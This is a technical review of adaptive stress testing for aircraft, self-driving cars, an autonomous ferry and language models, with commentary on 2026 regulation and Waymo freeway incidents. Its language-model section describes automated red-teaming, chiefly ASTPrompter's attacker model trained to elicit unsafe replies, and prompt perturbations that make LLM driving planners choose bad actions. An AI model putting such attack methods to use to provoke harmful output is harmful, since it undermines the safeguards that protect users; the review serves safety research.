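The two simulators in the fourth pair differed most. In the detailed one, the car had a simulated lidar with 30 beams, and its software used the readings to map which patches of ground were occupied and how the objects in them were moving. The solver controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and a single error, which it added to the distance reading of every beam that hit an object. The simpler simulator had no lidar, so the failure found there included no lidar errors, and the network had to learn how to use them in the detailed simulator.

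The table compares the two-stage method with searching the detailed simulator directly. In the second stage, the network could start untrained or keep what it had learned in the less detailed simulator.

| Difference | Direct search, detailed steps | Two-stage, cheap steps | Two-stage, detailed steps (untrained network) | Two-stage, detailed steps (reused network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
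| Rounded values | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracker | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No lidar | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

Reusing the network was faster in all three cases where it was possible. In other trials, however, an untrained network found a failure and a reused one did not. Koren and colleagues suspect that the reused network had settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the reused network first and starting again with an untrained one if the first finds no failure.

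These counts measure the time to a first failure, which may not be close to the most likely one. But the failures from the two-stage method had higher rewards than those from the direct search, for example −386 against −511 with lidar. The paper gives a single result for each method, so it is unclear how much the counts would vary between training runs.

### The cost of the cheap steps

Koren and colleagues count only detailed simulation steps when they report the savings. With longer time steps and an untrained network, the two-stage method used 19,760 detailed steps instead of 44,800, or 44.1% as many. It also used 25,600 low-fidelity steps, so it took slightly more steps in total. It saves computation only if a low-fidelity step requires less than a detailed one.

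The next table gives the break-even compute for a step in the less detailed simulator, as a share of the compute for a step in the detailed one. Above this share, searching directly in the detailed simulator would have taken less compute.

| Difference | Untrained network | Reused network |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 98% | 116% |
| Rounded values | 59% | 77% |
| No tracker | 23% | 38% |
| No lidar | 129% | not possible |

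A low-fidelity simulator that generates no sensor data should easily meet these limits. But if the low-fidelity version is just the detailed simulator run with longer time steps, each step may take about as much computation as before. The two-stage method with an untrained network would then save almost no computation.

The counts also hold only if the simulator can start in the middle of a run. If it cannot save and reload its state, which the ACAS X prototype could not do, it has to replay the earlier steps on every attempt, so short runs near the end would take as much computation as full ones.

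### The DriveSim trial and other industrial tests

For DriveSim, the faster simulator was the original crossing simulator, which ran for 265,450 steps. Even at a hundredth of a second per step, that would take about 45 minutes, compared with 27 days at DriveSim's speed. The second stage then found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps. The trial did not include a direct search in DriveSim, so it does not show how much time the method saved.

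The car under test used the same simple driving model as the earlier crossing tests. The trial therefore shows that AST can work with an industrial simulator, but gives little evidence about whether it can find faults in industrial driving software. NVIDIA was directly involved through Ahmed Nassar, one of the three authors, who worked there. The 2026 truck test in the previous section did test a company's own driving software.

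Starting from failures found in a less detailed simulator also steers the search away from failures that occur only in the detailed one. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want a likely and instructive failure, not an estimate of the total risk. It is still a serious limitation for sensor testing. If a camera fails to see a pedestrian against a low sun, a simulator without cameras cannot produce a similar failure to start from. A tester could reserve some computing time for searching the detailed simulator directly.

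### Searching without a miss distance

The backward algorithm must start from a known failure, and neural networks have trouble finding one without a miss distance. That distance is hard to define for some failures. For instance, there is no obvious way to measure how close a program came to losing track of another car.

Go-explore was the solver that succeeded in the hardest of Koren and Kochenderfer's 2020 crossing tests. They adapted it from a program that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to complete several tasks before earning any reward.

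The algorithm stores promising situations as *cells*. In the game, each cell represents a simplified version of the game's state. AST treats the simulator as a black box and can't see its state, so the AST version labels each cell with the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. Each cell also holds the full list of disturbances that led to it. The algorithm picks a cell, favouring those with good expected rewards and few visits, replays that cell's disturbances, and then continues with random ones. When a new run reaches an existing cell with a better score, the new run's list replaces the old one.

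The labels are crude, so a pedestrian who has walked straight across for three seconds and one who has turned back share a cell if their latest disturbances are similar. The algorithm then keeps only one history and may discard the one that would have led to a collision.

Koren and Kochenderfer also used the backward algorithm in this study to improve failures within a single simulator. In the easiest version of the crossing, where the best possible reward was zero, it brought the results of the tree search and the neural network very close to zero. It also improved go-explore's result, but that was still worse than the neural network's result without the backward algorithm. In the hardest version, it improved the failure that go-explore found.

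Part of the improvement may come from extra computation. The backward algorithm ran for as many iterations as the first search, with batches ten times as large. The researchers did not test whether the original solvers would have improved as much with the same extra time.

### Simulated rain on recorded roads

Another way to avoid generating sensor data is to alter real recordings. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues added simulated rain to lidar recordings and searched for errors in how the software perceived other vehicles. Ford and Mercedes-Benz helped fund the work.

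In the system under test, a neural network detected vehicles in each lidar scan, a tracker linked the detections over time, and a second neural network predicted where each vehicle would go. Testing these components separately can miss failures, because a small detection error may grow into a large prediction error.

The first test involved a single vehicle turning left. The solver could delete lidar points from the vehicle, and the disturbance model gave each point an independent 10% chance of disappearing. Deleting 15 points from the front of the vehicle in one scan reversed its apparent heading, and the software then predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction.

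Delecki and colleagues compared AST with Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), which uses the internals of the detection network to find the points the network relies on most. ISO attacks each scan separately, and it deleted 112 points in total. Under the disturbance model, deleting a point is one ninth as likely as keeping it. If both runs contained the same number of points, the AST failure was about 10<sup>92</sup> times as likely as the ISO failure. But this calculation assumes that points are deleted independently, which is doubtful, since spray or an obstruction would probably hide neighbouring points together.

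The main test used 123 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each scene was about 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. A physics-based program simulated rain by removing points, adding errors to distances and creating false reflections from raindrops. Tracking failed if the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m. Prediction failed if even the best of the software's top five predictions ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. Errors that also occurred without rain did not count.

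The solver was a tree search with up to 2,000 iterations per scene. Its reward included a fixed penalty for runs without a failure but did not include miss distance. The table compares the share of scenes in which it found a failure with the share for a random search using the same number of iterations.

| Failures counted | Rain, mm per hour | AST | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | 20, 30 or 40 | 51.2% | 25.1% |
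| Tracking or prediction | 5, 10 or 15 | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Prediction only | 5, 10 or 15 | 29.3% | 21.9% |

AST took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so random search could have made 50% more tries in the same time as AST. AST's advantage was clear in heavy rain but modest in lighter rain. The random search results also show that these perception errors are much more common than collisions between airliners, which makes direct sampling a stronger alternative to AST here.

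ISO found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but it used targeted attacks, making changes that rain would be unlikely to produce. When the researchers counted only prediction failures, ISO found none, because it tends to stop the software from detecting a vehicle, and the software can't predict the motion of a vehicle it hasn't detected. For the same reason, all the failures in the first two rows of the table were tracking failures. Testers who count several kinds of failure in the same test may therefore see only the kind that happens first.

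In one prediction failure, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left started driving straight ahead. With simulated rain, that vehicle appeared to the software to be turning right, across the front of the car. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this error could make a self-driving car brake hard for no reason. But the recording plays the same way whatever the software perceives, so the test could not show whether the car would brake or whether a few more scans would correct the mistake.

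The researchers also left out scenes from other weather conditions. Real recordings in rain could help establish whether the simulated rain causes realistic errors.

### When a simulated failure counts as evidence

A failure in simulation predicts that a real car would fail in the same way. Engineers can check this by reproducing the failure on a test track or by finding a fault in the software that does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because the simulator may not model whatever would cause one.

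AST also requires more of a simulator than ordinary testing does, because it searches for unusual conditions, where engineers often have the least real data to check the simulator against. If the simulator is wrong there, the solver may find failures that depend on the error.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. The regulation has since been amended, but its original text lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and driving conditions. Manufacturers must store every version that produced data for certification and be able to trace results to the version that produced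 them. The assessment sets the limits within which the simulation can support approval.

The assessment also considers where the simulation's input data came from. For AST, this should include the disturbance model. Even with a perfect lidar simulation, AST could rank failures wrongly if the probabilities assigned to pedestrian movements were guesses, as they were in the crossing tests.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that their virtual testing tools are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object to the main regulation, so it cannot take effect before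 the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The forum also approved parallel rules for countries that use a different approval system, including the United States. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each of these countries must still decide whether to adopt the rules into national law.

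Both sets of rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in service and on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described this approach in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of rFpro, a company that sells driving simulators, interprets the draft as setting no required level of detail for simulations. On this reading, a simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk, and manufacturers must document its limitations and explain any differences from real-world results.

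Assessors may run their own simulations. They could use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, within the simulator's limits, under an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They could also vary the starting conditions and other settings to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative, according to a related text from GlobalAutoRegs. AST could help choose these variations, since a manufacturer's examples may miss the conditions in which the software is weakest.

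### Road works and police cars on the freeway

Two incidents in California in November 2026 show how much a driving simulator has to include. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

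Waymo and the European Commission had both foreseen these kinds of events. When freeway rides began in November 2025, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The European Commission's 2022 text requires tests with road works and with officers who signal the vehicle to stop, if these are relevant to where the vehicle will drive.

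Whatever methods Waymo uses, a stress test could find such failures only if its simulator contained the events that led to them. If the disturbance model included only sensor noise and the movements of ordinary traffic, the solver could not choose a closed lane or a police traffic break. A tester could instead put a closure in the starting scene, as the ACAS X tests did with converging aircraft. The solver could then vary whether a cone is missing, a lorry hides a sign, or a car ahead drives into the closed lane. For a traffic break, it could vary how the patrol cars move and how much room they leave beside them.

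The definition of failure would also need to include entering a closed lane or passing a patrol car during a traffic break. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a search only for collisions would have counted similar runs as safe.

A closure that confuses the software in one car may well confuse the next car with the same software. Treating the three cars as independent would therefore make the estimated probability of the 5 November incident far too low.

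Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in between. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Replaying the May incidents would test whether new software handles those particular closures. Testing it on other closures would require a search that varies the layout of cones, signs and lights, in a simulator that reproduces how they appear to the car's sensors.

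## Beyond aircraft and cars: an autonomous ferry and language models

Using AST on a new kind of system means deciding again what the disturbances are, how likely each one is and what counts as a failure. Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, kept most of the set-up from the aircraft tests when they applied AST to a small passenger ferry, but two American groups that tested language models had to change much more.

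### A ferry that can only change its speed

The milliAmpere 2 ferry carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in September 2022. It follows a fixed route and avoids other boats only by changing its speed, which can range from 1.2 m/s forwards to 0.2 m/s in reverse.

Hjelmeland, Mengshoel and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System*, let the solver steer another boat and counted any collision between it and the autonomous ferry as a failure. The search found collisions, but the ferry's software was not at fault in most of the early ones. The team therefore changed the optimisation problem, ending up with four versions, and used a clustering program to group the failures.

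Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel (2024), in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, ran a further test with one or two other boats. Each second, the solver gave each of these boats a speed and heading to aim for, and added errors to the ferry's estimates of where they were. The boats did not try to avoid the ferry. A run failed if the ferry entered a diamond-shaped zone around a boat. The zone extended 32.5 m ahead of the boat and 22.5 m behind it and to each side. It allowed for the size of both vessels and a safety margin, so a "collision" may leave open water between them.

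Most of the first failures were boats running into a ferry that had stopped, much like the pedestrians who walked into a stationary car. Vatle and colleagues then counted a collision only if the ferry was moving. This removes many useless results, but it also leaves out collisions in which the ferry stops in front of a ship too large to turn away. The search also cannot find cases where the ferry waits forever behind an obstacle, because waiting does not count as a collision.

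### Late turns and a four-second gap

In one failure, a boat heading west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision. The boat was moving at 4.6 m/s at impact, and the ferry at 0.73 m/s. Even if the ferry had switched instantly to its full reverse speed when the boat turned, it would have ended up only 6.5 m from where it was hit, while the boat could travel about 32 m in seven seconds at its impact speed. An engineer learns little from this failure, as with the one in which an aircraft suddenly dived at another.

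The disturbance model may encourage such late turns. The boat's initial heading is the most likely one at every step, so a boat that changes course loses reward for each second it stays on the new course. If the new course is two standard deviations from the initial one, each second on it lowers the log-likelihood by 2. Turning seven seconds before the collision therefore lowers it by 14 in total, while turning 30 seconds before lowers it by 60. Real boats often turn and then hold their new course. A model that assigned a low probability to turning and a high probability to holding the new course would not favour late turns in this way.

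A failure with two boats is more informative. The ferry was caught between them and planned to pass behind the second, which then turned across the ferry's path. The ferry updates its estimates of other boats' positions only every four seconds. It had last done so 3.6 seconds before the collision, so the next update was due 0.4 seconds after it. An engineer could rerun the encounter with more frequent updates to see whether the four-second interval mattered.

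The researchers also compared the two types of connection that NASA's AdaStress package offers. With the black-box connection, which accepts only random seeds, 4,035 of 50,000 runs failed, compared with 4,493 with the gray-box connection. Hiding the simulator's state therefore seems to reduce the number of failures found only slightly. But the counts do not show which search found the more likely failures, and without a failure rate for random runs, it is unclear how much either search helped.

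In *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023) tried to cut the computing time, because a single run of such a simulator can take a second or more. Their tree search periodically commits to its most visited branch, saves the simulator's state there and starts later runs from that point. Committing to one step at a time in a 100-step run would roughly halve the number of steps to simulate. They also trained neural networks on earlier searches to pick promising disturbances.

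Their published objective, like the derivation by Lee and colleagues, adds the product of the likelihoods to the collision bonus instead of the sum of the log-likelihoods. If the objective were computed this way, likelihood would have almost no effect, because a computer working to the usual 16 digits gets exactly 100 when it adds 10<sup>−20</sup> to 100.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a stress test of a larger ship that meets two others. The solver chooses waypoints along the other ships' routes instead of steering them every second. The tested ship's software handles threats one at a time, in order of priority. The researchers knew beforehand that it could not account for both ships at once, so the test was a search for the effects of a known weakness, as at the pedestrian crossing.

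### Language models as drivers

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested language models that drive a car on a simulated motorway. The model reads a description of the positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes of nearby cars, and picks one of five actions: move left, move right, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

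The disturbances are changes to this text. The solver can set the driving style to cautious or aggressive, remove any of the four kinds of sensor reading, remove the worked examples, add noise to the readings, or shuffle the order of the details. At least one kind of reading has to remain, so there are 15 combinations. With two driving styles and three other changes that are either on or off, there are 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompt settings.

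The researchers freeze the simulation at one moment and search for settings that lead the model to make bad decisions. The tree search adds one change at a time, up to seven in all, and samples five answers from the model after each change. A path through the tree is therefore a list of edits to one prompt, rather than a series of events in time as in the aircraft tests.

Three scores can take the place of a collision. Two measure how much the five answers vary. One of these is *entropy*, which is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if all five differ. Three answers to accelerate and two to slow down give an entropy of 0.42. The third score is the negative of the average reward that the chosen actions earn in the driving simulator, which rewards driving fast without crashing.

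Disagreement among a model's answers is a poor proxy for a crash. A model that answers "accelerate" five times while closing in on a lorry has an entropy of 0, while one that gives a mix of two safe actions scores 0.42. The score based on driving reward measures danger better, but the tester has to estimate that reward.

For each edit, the solver receives the change in the score, so the total for a path is the score of the final prompt. This total doesn't depend on how likely the edits are. If each sensor failed independently once in 1,000 trips, three would fail on the same trip once in a billion trips, yet the search penalizes this no more than shuffling the text. Chakraborty and colleagues note that testers could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures.

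The team ran the search on 20 driving situations for each of three models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) and Qwen 3 (8 billion). The table shows, for searches guided by entropy, how often a prompt setting produced at least three different actions in five answers.

| Model | Search of nearly all 240 settings | 60 settings, up to seven edits | 60 settings, up to five edits |
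|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that searching a quarter of the settings describes a model about as well as searching all of them. But judging by the same figures, guiding the search seems to have made little difference. Sixty settings picked at random would have about the same share of inconsistent answers as the full set, while a search that concentrated on bad settings should have found a clearly higher share. There are also only 240 settings, so testers can try them all. For 20 situations, that takes 24,000 answers, which the researchers say can cost more than $100.

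The team then used the results in new driving situations. Some of the prompts made Qwen crash the car, but it was difficult to cause crashes consistently. The team also tried to predict when a model would give three or more different answers. These predictions scored from 45% to 88%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. In preliminary tests on a lunar lander and a robot moving through a crowd, many changes to the prompt led Qwen to choose actions such as steering away from the goal or exceeding the speed limit.

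Chakraborty and colleagues report that their paper was accepted for a 2026 conference volume, but all three models it tests date from 2025 or earlier, and it leaves tests of more capable closed models to future work. Its failure rates are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Qwen, which the researchers describe as the most capable of the three, was also the most consistent, so newer models may well do better on this test.

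### Harmful replies to likely text

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the likelihood term in *ASTPrompter*. They trained one language model, the attacker, to continue an ordinary online conversation so that a second model would reply with harmful text. Both were *base models*, which continue a text and have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. A reply counted as a failure if a third program, Llama Guard 3, estimated that the probability of it being unsafe was above 50%.

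The reward has three weighted parts. The attacker scores more if the reply is unsafe, if the attacker's text and the reply are unsafe when read together, and if the tested model assigns a high probability to the attacker's text. During training, the attacker writes two continuations, the tested model replies to both, and the attacker learns to prefer the one with the higher reward.

The likelihood part is an average per *token*, a word or piece of a word. The researchers report it as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 39 means the model gives tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 1 in 39. The table compares sources of text against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

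| Source of the attacking text | Unsafe replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained with the AST reward | 39.0% | 39 |
| Model trained on a collection of toxic prompts | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 5.7% | 83 |
| Attacks written by people | 3.0% | 72 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 21 |

The trained attacker caused more than five times as many unsafe replies as the best alternative. These figures come from a single training run. Two of the alternatives produced more likely text than the trained attacker, although Hardy and colleagues write that their method beat every alternative on likelihood.

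Averaging per token makes differences in likelihood look small. The paper describes the attacks as 2.1 times as likely as AdvPrompter's, but that is the ratio for one token. For 20-token texts with these average perplexities, the ratio is about 3 million. By the same calculation, a text from the trained attacker is about 160,000 times less likely than one from the untrained model, although the paper says that training barely changed perplexity.

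With little or no weight on likelihood, the attacker caused more unsafe replies but wrote less natural text than it did with a higher weight. Yet among the texts from any one method, the more likely ones tended to cause unsafe replies more often. Both findings can hold because an attacker rewarded only for harm can gain a few extra successes from odd wording, even if odd wording usually fails.

The problem of blame also arises here. Hardy and colleagues made sure each conversation started harmlessly, but the reward does not require the attacker's text to be harmless. They report that many attacks contained stereotypes, sexual material or polarising political content. If the attacker writes something offensive and the tested model continues with similar text, the attacker is partly responsible.

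Tests across four models also showed that the choice of attacker mattered far more than the choice of system under test. When an attacker based on Mistral wrote the text, the average estimated probability of an unsafe reply was 66% to 76%, whichever model replied. With an attacker based on TinyLlama, it was 6% to 7%. To measure the tested model's own contribution, testers could count only failures in which Llama Guard rates the attacker's text as safe.

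The attacks could still be useful for training. Hardy and colleagues used some to train GPT-2, a small, old model, to avoid unsafe text. Its average unsafe score fell from 0.082 to 0.046 on one set of test conversations and from 0.160 to 0.076 on another. They did not attack models trained as assistants, leaving that for later work.

### Looking for wrong answers without likelihood

In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used tree search to find questions that language models answer wrongly. Each node in the tree is a question the model has already tried. One part of the search generates questions on new topics, and the other varies the details of an earlier question. The search chooses nodes with a formula like the one in the ACAS X tests, but uses the share of follow-up questions answered wrongly instead of the average return.

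Another language model writes the questions, using web searches and short computer programs to establish the correct answers. Accurate answers matter because if the answer key is wrong for a certain kind of question, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the search returns to that kind of question. Similarly, a stress test in a driving simulator returns to scenarios where the simulator's errors produce apparent failures.

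The 12 models got 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrong, across questions based on five standard tests. As with ACAS X, these rates do not measure how often errors occur in normal use. Huang and colleagues examined four of the models more closely. Their program sorted the wrong answers into 10 to 19 groups, compared with 2 to 6 for errors on the original tests. In the models for which they report the figure, about a third to a half of the errors did not fit into any group.

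The search does not account for how often people ask each question. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions wrong on a topic that accounts for one question in a million, and 2% wrong on a topic that accounts for one in a hundred. The second topic produces 250 times as many wrong answers, but a search guided by failure rate ranks the first higher. Huang and colleagues found that errors in newer models tend to form small, specialised groups, including one on hyperfine splitting in atomic physics. As common errors disappear, a larger share of a search that leaves out likelihood may go to questions that few people ask.

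That can still be the right choice for a developer who wants to know every weakness, or for a model that will be used in a specialised field. *STELLAR*, another search method, looks for inappropriate replies by varying the style and content of a text and adding disturbances to it.

### What the probability of a prompt means

In the aircraft tests by Lee and colleagues, the pilots' manoeuvres had the same probabilities with ACAS X as with TCAS, as long as neither system had issued an advisory.

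*ASTPrompter* takes the probability of a text from the model under test. This probability measures how likely that model is to write the text itself, not how often a user would type it. Text from the Qwen-based attacker had a perplexity of about 3 when Qwen was the tested model and 12 when Llama was. This is like the probability of a gust depending on which autopilot is flying. Training the tested model can also change a prompt's score even if what users write stays the same.

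This probability does have a clear meaning when a model continues its own writing. It is then the chance that the model reaches a dangerous passage without anyone steering it there, provided that the model draws its words from the same distribution. Hardy and colleagues also say that attacks with a higher probability are more likely to arise in harmless use. That is plausible, but testing it would require records of what people write.

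Even a distribution fitted to such records would differ from one for wind. People can express the same request in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording may be tiny even if the request is common. A tester would need to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that cause the same failure. Unlike wind, people can also look for weaknesses and learn from each other. Once someone publishes a prompt that defeats a model, others can copy it, and a prompt that was rare last month may become common.

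Language models that drive are an easier case. Engineers can measure how often a speed sensor fails or how large its errors are, and these figures mean the same thing as in other stress tests. With them, the search by Chakraborty and colleagues could distinguish a bad decision that follows one common sensor fault from one that requires three rare faults.

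## How it compares with other ways of finding failures in simulation

AST is one of several methods for finding failures in simulation. All of them need a definition of failure and control over the disturbances, and nearly all use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. In their survey, Corso and colleagues sort these methods by whether they aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate how often the system fails.

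Each question has a simple answer in the three-step example, where two aircraft start 300 ft apart in altitude and a failure occurs if random movements close more than 200 ft of that gap. The system can fail, for instance if one step closes 201 ft and the others close nothing. The most likely failure closes just over 66.7 ft in each step. The probability of failure is 1.9 in a million.

All nine tools in the survey could search for a failure, but only the AST Toolbox looked for the most likely one, and only one commercial product estimated the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification and probability estimation as sampling-based methods and treats formal methods separately. The survey and the textbook both come largely from the group that developed AST.

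### Searching for any violation

Falsification needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to breaking a requirement. Most tools use *robustness*, which they calculate from the requirement itself. Two aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision if they always stay at least 500 ft apart horizontally or 100 ft apart vertically. The robustness of a run is then

$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\bigl(d_h(t)-500,\;d_v(t)-100\bigr),$$

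where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet at time $t$. Enough distance in either direction keeps the aircraft safe, so the larger margin counts at each moment. The worst moment then sets the score for the run. A negative score means that the run broke the requirement.

Suppose the aircraft are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 220 ft vertically at one moment, and 400 ft horizontally and 160 ft vertically at the next. The margins at the two moments are 1,000 ft and 60 ft, so the robustness is the smaller one, 60 ft. If the vertical distance at the second moment were 70 ft, the robustness would be −30 ft.

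The same rules work for any requirement in temporal logic. An "or" takes the larger of its parts' margins, and an "and" takes the smaller. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. A tester therefore does not have to design a miss distance by hand, which is usually necessary in AST.

But robustness can mislead a search when it combines quantities with different scales. Two aircraft 600 ft apart horizontally at the same altitude score 100. Two aircraft with one 150 ft directly above the other score 50, so they seem closer to failure. If the tester divides each margin by its limit, the scores become 0.2 and 0.5, and the first pair seems closer to failure instead.

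S-TaLiRo is a widely used falsification tool for MATLAB, an engineering programming environment. The tester supplies a simulator and a requirement. S-TaLiRo represents each disturbance over the whole run with a limited set of numbers, such as the wind strength at a few moments. It then searches for the values that give the lowest robustness.

One of its search methods is *simulated annealing*. The search starts from a random run and repeatedly tries a similar one. It always moves to a run with lower robustness, but sometimes also accepts one with higher robustness, which helps it escape local minima. The probability of accepting an increase of $\Delta$ is $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.02 per foot, the search accepts an increase of 30 ft 55% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.2, it accepts the same increase 0.25% of the time. Raising $\beta$ during the search lets it explore widely at first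 and accept fewer increases later.

Minimising robustness favours severe failures over likely ones. In the three-step example, robustness is lowest when the whole 300 ft is closed, and even the most likely way of closing it is about 600,000 times less likely than the failure AST looks for. This matters less when a requirement has to hold whatever happens, or when nobody knows how likely each disturbance is. For instance, a common test problem for falsification tools is to determine whether any use of the throttle and brake can make an automatic gearbox change gear too often. An engineer can do this without knowing how often drivers press the pedals in each way.

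### Other ways to guide the search

*Bayesian optimisation* suits slow simulators. At the speed of the DriveSim trial, a run of 50 steps takes more than seven minutes, so each run should be chosen carefully. The method fits a statistical model to the scores of earlier runs, then uses it to predict the score of any untried run and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm next simulates a run that looks dangerous or whose predicted score is very uncertain. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many disturbances or many runs. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that reduces this problem by fitting separate local models to promising regions.

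The *rapidly exploring random tree* comes from robot path planning. The algorithm picks a random target state, finds the nearest state already reached, and looks for a disturbance that moves the simulator from there towards the target. It adds the new state to the tree and repeats, so the tree spreads into unexplored areas. In tests of an adaptive cruise control system, a version that grew backwards from a collision was better at finding rare failures but needed more computation.

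These trees need access to the simulator's state, which the ACAS X prototype did not expose. They also need a measure of the distance between states, and Lee and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define one when a state mixes different types of variables. Another planner, Las Vegas tree search, tries extreme and long-lasting disturbances first because they are more likely to break a system. AST's likelihood reward instead steers the search away from such disturbances because they are improbable.

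*Dense reinforcement learning* addresses the rarity of dangerous events in driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the safety-critical ones. They then used the trained network to control the surrounding traffic so that dangerous situations occurred more often, and reported that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Because they wanted to estimate crash rates, they also had to correct for the extra danger they had added.

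### Estimating how often a system fails

Direct Monte Carlo sampling estimates the probability of failure by counting failures, but Moss warns that the estimate for a very rare failure may be zero. *Importance sampling* draws disturbances from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, that makes failures common. It then weights each failure to correct for the change, as Lipkis and Agogino did for their runway problem.

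In the three-step example, the natural mean of each step is 0 ft. A tester can shift it to 66.7 ft and keep the standard deviation at 25 ft. The aircraft then close 200 ft on average, so about half the runs fail. The weight of a failing run, its likelihood under the disturbance model divided by its likelihood under the proposal, depends here only on the total distance $c$ that the aircraft close, in feet:

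$$w=e^{-8(c-100)/75}.$$

The estimated probability of failure is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

| Total closed (ft) | Failure | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | no | 0 |
| 200 | yes, just | 2.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 220 | yes | 2.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 250 | yes | 1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

The average over all runs, including the zeros, is about 1.9 in a million. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 7% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 99 million runs to be as accurate.

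A poor choice of proposal can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the tester had found only the failure with a single jump of 200 ft, and shifted just the first step to a mean of 200 ft. Half the runs would still fail, and the estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions. But most failing runs would have weights below 10<sup>−13</sup>, and nearly all of the true probability would come from rare runs with much larger weights. A sample of 1,000 runs would probably miss those and give an estimate thousands of times too low.

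AST can help with probability estimation by showing where to centre the proposal distribution. But if the system can also fail in a quite different way, a proposal centred on one failure may never sample the other, and the tester would not be able to tell from the results.

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure in stages and does not need a good proposal in advance. In the example, about one run in ten closes at least 55 ft. The tester keeps those runs, copies them to restore the original number, and varies the copies slightly. About one in ten of the new runs closes at least 101 ft. The tester repeats the process with thresholds of 134, 161 and 185 ft, and about 19% of the last group close more than 200 ft. The estimated probability of closing more than 200 ft is therefore 0.1⁵ × 0.19, or 1.9 in a million.

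### Does the most likely failure resemble real failures?

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 300 tosses is 300 heads. Nobody will ever see that sequence, because a typical one has about 180 heads. The most likely path in a simulator can be just as unusual.

A run of 50 steps with six independent, normally distributed disturbances in each has 300 random numbers. The most likely value of each number is zero, but each usually differs from zero by a moderate amount. If the 300 numbers are coordinates, a typical run lies √300, or about 17, standard deviations from the point where they are all zero. The chance that a random run lies within 10 standard deviations of that point is below 10<sup>−28</sup>.

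Suppose a failure requires the same push as in the three-step example, 4.6 standard deviations in one direction. The most likely failing path contains only that push, so it lies 4.6 standard deviations from zero. Failures that occur by chance lie about 18 standard deviations from zero, because they also contain ordinary noise in all the other directions.

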